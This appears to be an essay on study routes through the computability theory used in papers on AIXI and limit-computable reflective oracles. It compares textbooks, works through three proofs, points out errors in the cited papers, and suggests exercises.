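| Li and Vitányi | 5 | Sections 4.2, 4.5.2 and 4.5.3; Lemmas 4.5.1 and 4.5.3; Theorem 4.5.2 |
| Nies | 2 | Definitions 1.2.1 and 1.4.10; Theorem 1.4.13 |
| Rogers | 1 | Nothing |
| Hutter and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | Not yet published |
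| Soare (both books); Downey and Hirschfeldt | 0 | Nothing |

The numbered citations cover very little of these books. They refer only to two sections of chapter 4 in Li and Vitányi, parts of chapter 1 in Nies, and parts of chapter 5 and one equation elsewhere in Hutter. All the papers that cite Li and Vitányi, including Kusum's from 2026, use the third edition, so a second-hand copy of that edition is more convenient than the current one.

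Leike et al. and Wyeth et al. cite Kleene's *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952), which is not one of the eight books, for the recursion theorem. Fallenstein et al. cite Rogers for the same theorem, the only citation of Rogers in the six papers.

However, the citation count is a poor measure of what a reader needs. The six papers aren't independent, because five share an author with at least one other, and Wyeth was a mentor for the sixth. Nies's two citations are almost one, since Leike and Hutter use nearly the same paragraphs on the arithmetical hierarchy in both their papers. Authors also cite books to give credit. Fallenstein and colleagues mention Hutter's book only as an example of a theory that separates the agent from its environment, and their proofs don't depend on it.

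Authors often don't cite a source for facts they take for granted. Leike and Hutter give neither a proof nor a citation for their lemma on sums, products and quotients, although their main theorem depends on it. A count also misses theorems that authors didn't use but that would have shortened a proof, such as the low basis theorem.

The cited theorem numbers can be wrong. In the AIXI paper, Leike and Hutter cite Theorem 5.31 of Hutter's book for the fact that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but a few lines later they cite Theorem 5.36 for the same fact. Their Solomonoff paper and the 2016 paper both cite 5.36.

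### The advice in circulation

Hutter's recommendation page is for students who want a deep understanding of AI or a career researching artificial general intelligence. It is undated, but he has updated it since the 2024 textbook came out. He starts with general textbooks on AI and reinforcement learning. For the theory, he recommends learning computability from Hopcroft, Motwani and Ullman's automata textbook, then reading Li and Vitányi, and then his own 2005 book. He recommends the 2024 book as a gentler introduction.

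These first three theory books total about 1,600 pages, and Hutter doesn't say which chapters to read. He places the automata textbook in the third year of a degree and notes that its third edition is much simpler than the original. Its chapters 8 and 9 cover Turing machines and undecidable problems in a little over a hundred pages. They are a good first introduction, but they don't reach the arithmetical hierarchy or limit computability, which is where the target papers start to get difficult.

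An older recommendation reverses the order. In *recommended books*, Dai (2004) called Li and Vitányi's book required reading for members of the Everything list, a mailing list on the idea that all possible universes exist, and described Rogers as more optional. Dai suggested Li and Vitányi for questions such as why laws of physics exist, and Rogers for whether we should assume that our universe is computable. Discussing those questions requires knowing what "computable" means, but not how to prove that a set is Σ2-complete. Dai wrote before Hutter's first book came out, so the advice doesn't cover agents.

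In 2025, a new community site for researchers on AIXI and algorithmic information theory announced that Boumediene Hamzi would organise a reading group on the 2024 textbook. Unlike a book, a group gives people a timetable and someone to ask. But members who want to check lower bounds will have to learn more computability theory on their own.

People from other areas of theoretical AI safety have often studied probability, functional analysis and complexity theory, but not computability. Functional analysis helps with the fixed-point proof that reflective oracles exist. They have already learned to build reductions in complexity theory, so they mainly need to learn the arithmetical hierarchy and oracle machines.

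### Three routes and what they cost

| Route | Reading, in order | Book pages |
|---|---|---|
| From the papers backwards | The AIXI paper; then, as needed, Nies 1.1 to 1.4, Leike's thesis 4.1 and 4.2, and Li and Vitányi 4.2 and 4.5 to 4.5.3 | About 60 |
| Algorithmic information theory first | Automata textbook, chapters 8 and 9; the needed sections of Li and Vitányi; Hutter (2005), chapter 5; then the papers | About 200 |
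| Computability first | The needed sections of Soare (2016); the first eight pages of the survey by Diamondstone and colleagues; Li and Vitányi 4.2 and 4.5 to 4.5.3; Leike's thesis 4.1 and 4.2; then the papers | About 95 |

The page counts are rough, and a page of Nies takes far longer to read than a page of the automata textbook. The first and third routes leave out Kraft's inequality and the convergence theorem. A reader who wants to follow Kusum's bounds as well as the closure result should add the sections of Li and Vitányi on these two topics, which are about 30 more pages.

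The best way to compare the routes is to see how well each prepares a reader for particular proofs. The three proofs below come from different parts of the literature and require different preparation.

### First task: nearly optimal AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that a nearly optimal AIXI is limit computable. Their proof starts from the value of each action, which is a ratio of two quantities that a program can approximate from below.

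The numerator takes more work because it involves two limits. For each final step m, a program can compute rising approximations φ(m, k) to the expected reward up to step m, because sums and maxima of rising approximations also rise. The expected reward rises with m because rewards are never negative, so the program can combine the two limits by taking, at stage k, the largest of φ(1, k), φ(2, k), …, φ(k, k). This maximum never falls as k grows and converges to the full numerator.

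A reader working backwards from the paper will probably get stuck on the quotient. The cited pages of Nies are about sets of numbers and don't help. The paper's definition of limit computable uses the set of pairs (x, q) with f(x) > q, which causes trouble when f(x) = q. The easiest solution is to ignore that definition and work with converging guesses. If the guesses for the numerator and denominator converge and the denominator's limit isn't zero, their quotient converges too.

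Readers who started with algorithmic information theory have the least trouble here, because they have already practised approximating from below. They can follow the whole proof without knowing what Δ2 means, but they get stuck on the lower bounds, whose proofs reduce from a Π2 or Σ3 set.

Readers who started with Soare have the opposite problem. They know exactly what limit computability is, but not why an environment's probabilities may add up to less than one, or why the reward after an environment ends matters. Sections 4.1 and 4.2 of the thesis explain both.

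### Second task: a limit-computable reflective oracle

Readers can follow the search by Leike and colleagues without knowing Kolmogorov complexity. They need to understand oracle machines and rising approximations, and to know that a search with finitely many choices at each level eventually stops changing its early choices.

A reader who follows the references backwards soon leaves computability theory. The search relies on the existence proof by Fallenstein and colleagues, which relies on Ky Fan's theorem, which requires functional analysis. It's better to accept that a reflective oracle exists and return to the proof later.

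Such a reader will also reach a step in the 2016 paper that doesn't work. The proof requires that the probability of a simulated oracle call returning 1 never fall when a partial oracle is extended, but under the paper's rule it can. Suppose a partial oracle at level 3 gives a query the value ½. The call then returns 1 with probability ½ − 1/16, or 14/32. A level-4 extension may lower the value to 7/16, and the probability then falls to 7/16 − 1/32, or 13/32. With the correction by Wyeth and colleagues, the two probabilities are ½ − ⅛ and 7/16 − 1/16, which both equal ⅜.

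Leike and colleagues also make a harmless slip when they say that the search has two possible starting points. It has three, because a partial oracle at level 1 can give the first query the value 0, ½ or 1. At level 10 there are 1,025¹⁰ partial oracles, or about 10³⁰. The search proves that a limit-computable oracle exists, but nobody could run it far enough to learn much from it.

Readers who learned computability from the automata textbook get stuck earliest, because they haven't met oracle machines. Sections 3.2 to 3.6 of Soare's 2016 book cover these. Readers on the computability-first route recognise the search as finding a path through a tree and can replace most of it with a basis theorem. They still need Nash's theorem from game theory or the fixed-point proof to show that the tree has a path.

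### Third task: Kusum's closure result

Let ρ be a predictor in the reflective class, the set of measures that machines with a given reflective oracle can sample. Kusum proves that if a program can compute another measure μ from ρ's predictions, whichever names it receives for them, then μ also belongs to the class. The proof builds a machine that samples from μ:

1. The machine runs the program that computes μ. When the program asks for one of ρ's predictions, the machine estimates it by querying the oracle.
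2. The machine stores each estimate and reuses it if the program repeats the request, so that all the estimates belong to one name.
3. The machine now has estimates of μ's probability that the next bit is a 1, and it uses coin tosses to output 1 with exactly that probability.

The machine can carry out the third step even though it never has the exact probability. Suppose the probability is 0.6. The machine treats its coin tosses as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if the number is below 0.6. If the first two digits are 01, the number is between ¼ and ½, so the machine can output 1 and stop. If the first three are 100, the number is between 0.5 and 0.625, so it needs more digits and perhaps a better estimate. The machine stops with probability one, so completing it changes nothing, and the resulting measure is μ.

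Starting from the paper works best for this task. Kusum defines almost everything the proof uses, and the missing fact about exact sampling is in the paper by Wyeth and colleagues. Readers of Li and Vitányi have seen programs that output approximations to real numbers, but they may get stuck on programs that take such approximations as input.

Computability textbooks can mislead readers here because their theorems assume that an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, so they don't apply directly to an oracle that answers at random. A program can approximate each output probability of an ordinary coin-tossing machine from below by simulating the possible tosses. This doesn't work if the machine also consults a random oracle whose answer probabilities the program doesn't know. Wyeth and colleagues therefore call the semimeasures that such machines generate "O-sampled" instead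 of "lower semicomputable with oracle access", the phrase Leike and colleagues had used.

A computability background helps with the next part of Kusum's paper, which shows that two measures can be close even when no program can compute one from the other's predictions. The construction starts with any measure ρ that gives every string a positive probability, and an infinite binary sequence u that no program can compute from ρ's predictions. At the nth of the histories 0, 10, 110 and so on, it doubles the odds that the next bit is 1 if the nth bit of u is 1, and halves them if that bit of u is 0. The new measure differs from ρ by at most a factor of two on every string. But no program can compute it from ρ's predictions, because such a program could also be used to compute u by comparing the two measures' odds.

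### Choosing between the routes

Reading computability first is the best route for someone who wants to check all three proofs. It requires about 35 more pages of books than starting from the papers, but those pages cover what the papers most often leave out. The remaining gaps, in agents and game theory, are small and easy to recognise.

Working backwards suits a reader who has a mathematics degree or only wants to understand the theorems. Someone without that background may find it hard to tell a gap in their knowledge from a mistake in the paper. Starting with algorithmic information theory takes the longest, partly because of the automata textbook, and doesn't cover oracle machines. It suits people mainly interested in prediction, who can shorten it by replacing the automata textbook with sections 1.5 to 2.2 of Soare's 2016 book.

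### Studying alone

Hutter warns students that websites and short articles are no substitute for working through a textbook, and that they need to do a fair number of exercises. Nies is the most convenient of the books for exercises because it includes solutions. Terwijn's notes are free, so a reader can try the subject before buying a book.

The target papers omit several proofs that make good exercises. One proves a lower bound for an agent that knows its environment and has a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter prove that the infinite-horizon version is Σ3-hard and list the changes needed to adapt that proof to this agent, but they don't write out the result. The infinite-horizon proof, which uses the iterative definition of value, goes as follows.

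If A is a Σ3 set, then n is in A exactly when there is an i such that for every t there is a k satisfying some computable condition. After a history that encodes n, action α gives no reward in any environment. In the ith environment, action β gives reward 1 at each step until a search for k fails, at which point the environment ends. Under the iterative definition, β therefore has a positive value in the ith environment only if every search succeeds. The agent faces a mixture of all these environments, so β has a positive value in the mixture exactly when n is in A. If the agent chooses α in a tie, it takes β exactly when n is in A.

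For the finite-lifetime agent, Leike and Hutter replace the repeated searches with a single search for k in each environment. They also swap the actions, so that the reward for α depends on the search and β guarantees a reward of 1. The exercise is to write out the proof that this agent is Π2-hard.

Leike and Hutter's Solomonoff paper has a good calculation for practising with semimeasures. An agent seeks percepts that are hard to predict, and two environments are equally likely. Action α produces a 0 with probability 0.1 in the first environment, a 1 with probability 0.1 in the second, and otherwise nothing. Action β produces a 0 with probability 0.5 in both, and otherwise nothing. Without normalising, the entropy is about 0.43 for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent takes β and learns nothing about which environment it is in. After normalising, the entropy is 1 for α and 0 for β.

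For more practice with the closure result, a reader can try the appendix to Kusum's paper, which extends the bound for incomplete models from the next bit to events about the next m bits. For m = 2, the reader can split the sequence into pairs twice, once starting from bit 1 and once from bit 2, prove a bound for each split, and add the two bounds.

Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, offer another way to practise. The mathematics library for the proof assistant Lean includes proofs of Kleene's recursion theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem, which show exactly what each theorem assumes. But learning Lean probably takes longer than learning the computability theory in the target papers, so this route mainly suits readers who already use Lean or want to formalise new results.

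An AI assistant can help a reader who is stuck, for example by explaining why the quotient of two limit-computable functions is limit computable. It's best to write out an attempt first and ask for the first wrong step, because going straight to the solution gives no practice in building reductions. It's also worth testing the assistant on a known mistake, such as the faulty step in the 2016 search, without mentioning that anything is wrong. If it defends the printed proof, the reader should check its other explanations more carefully.
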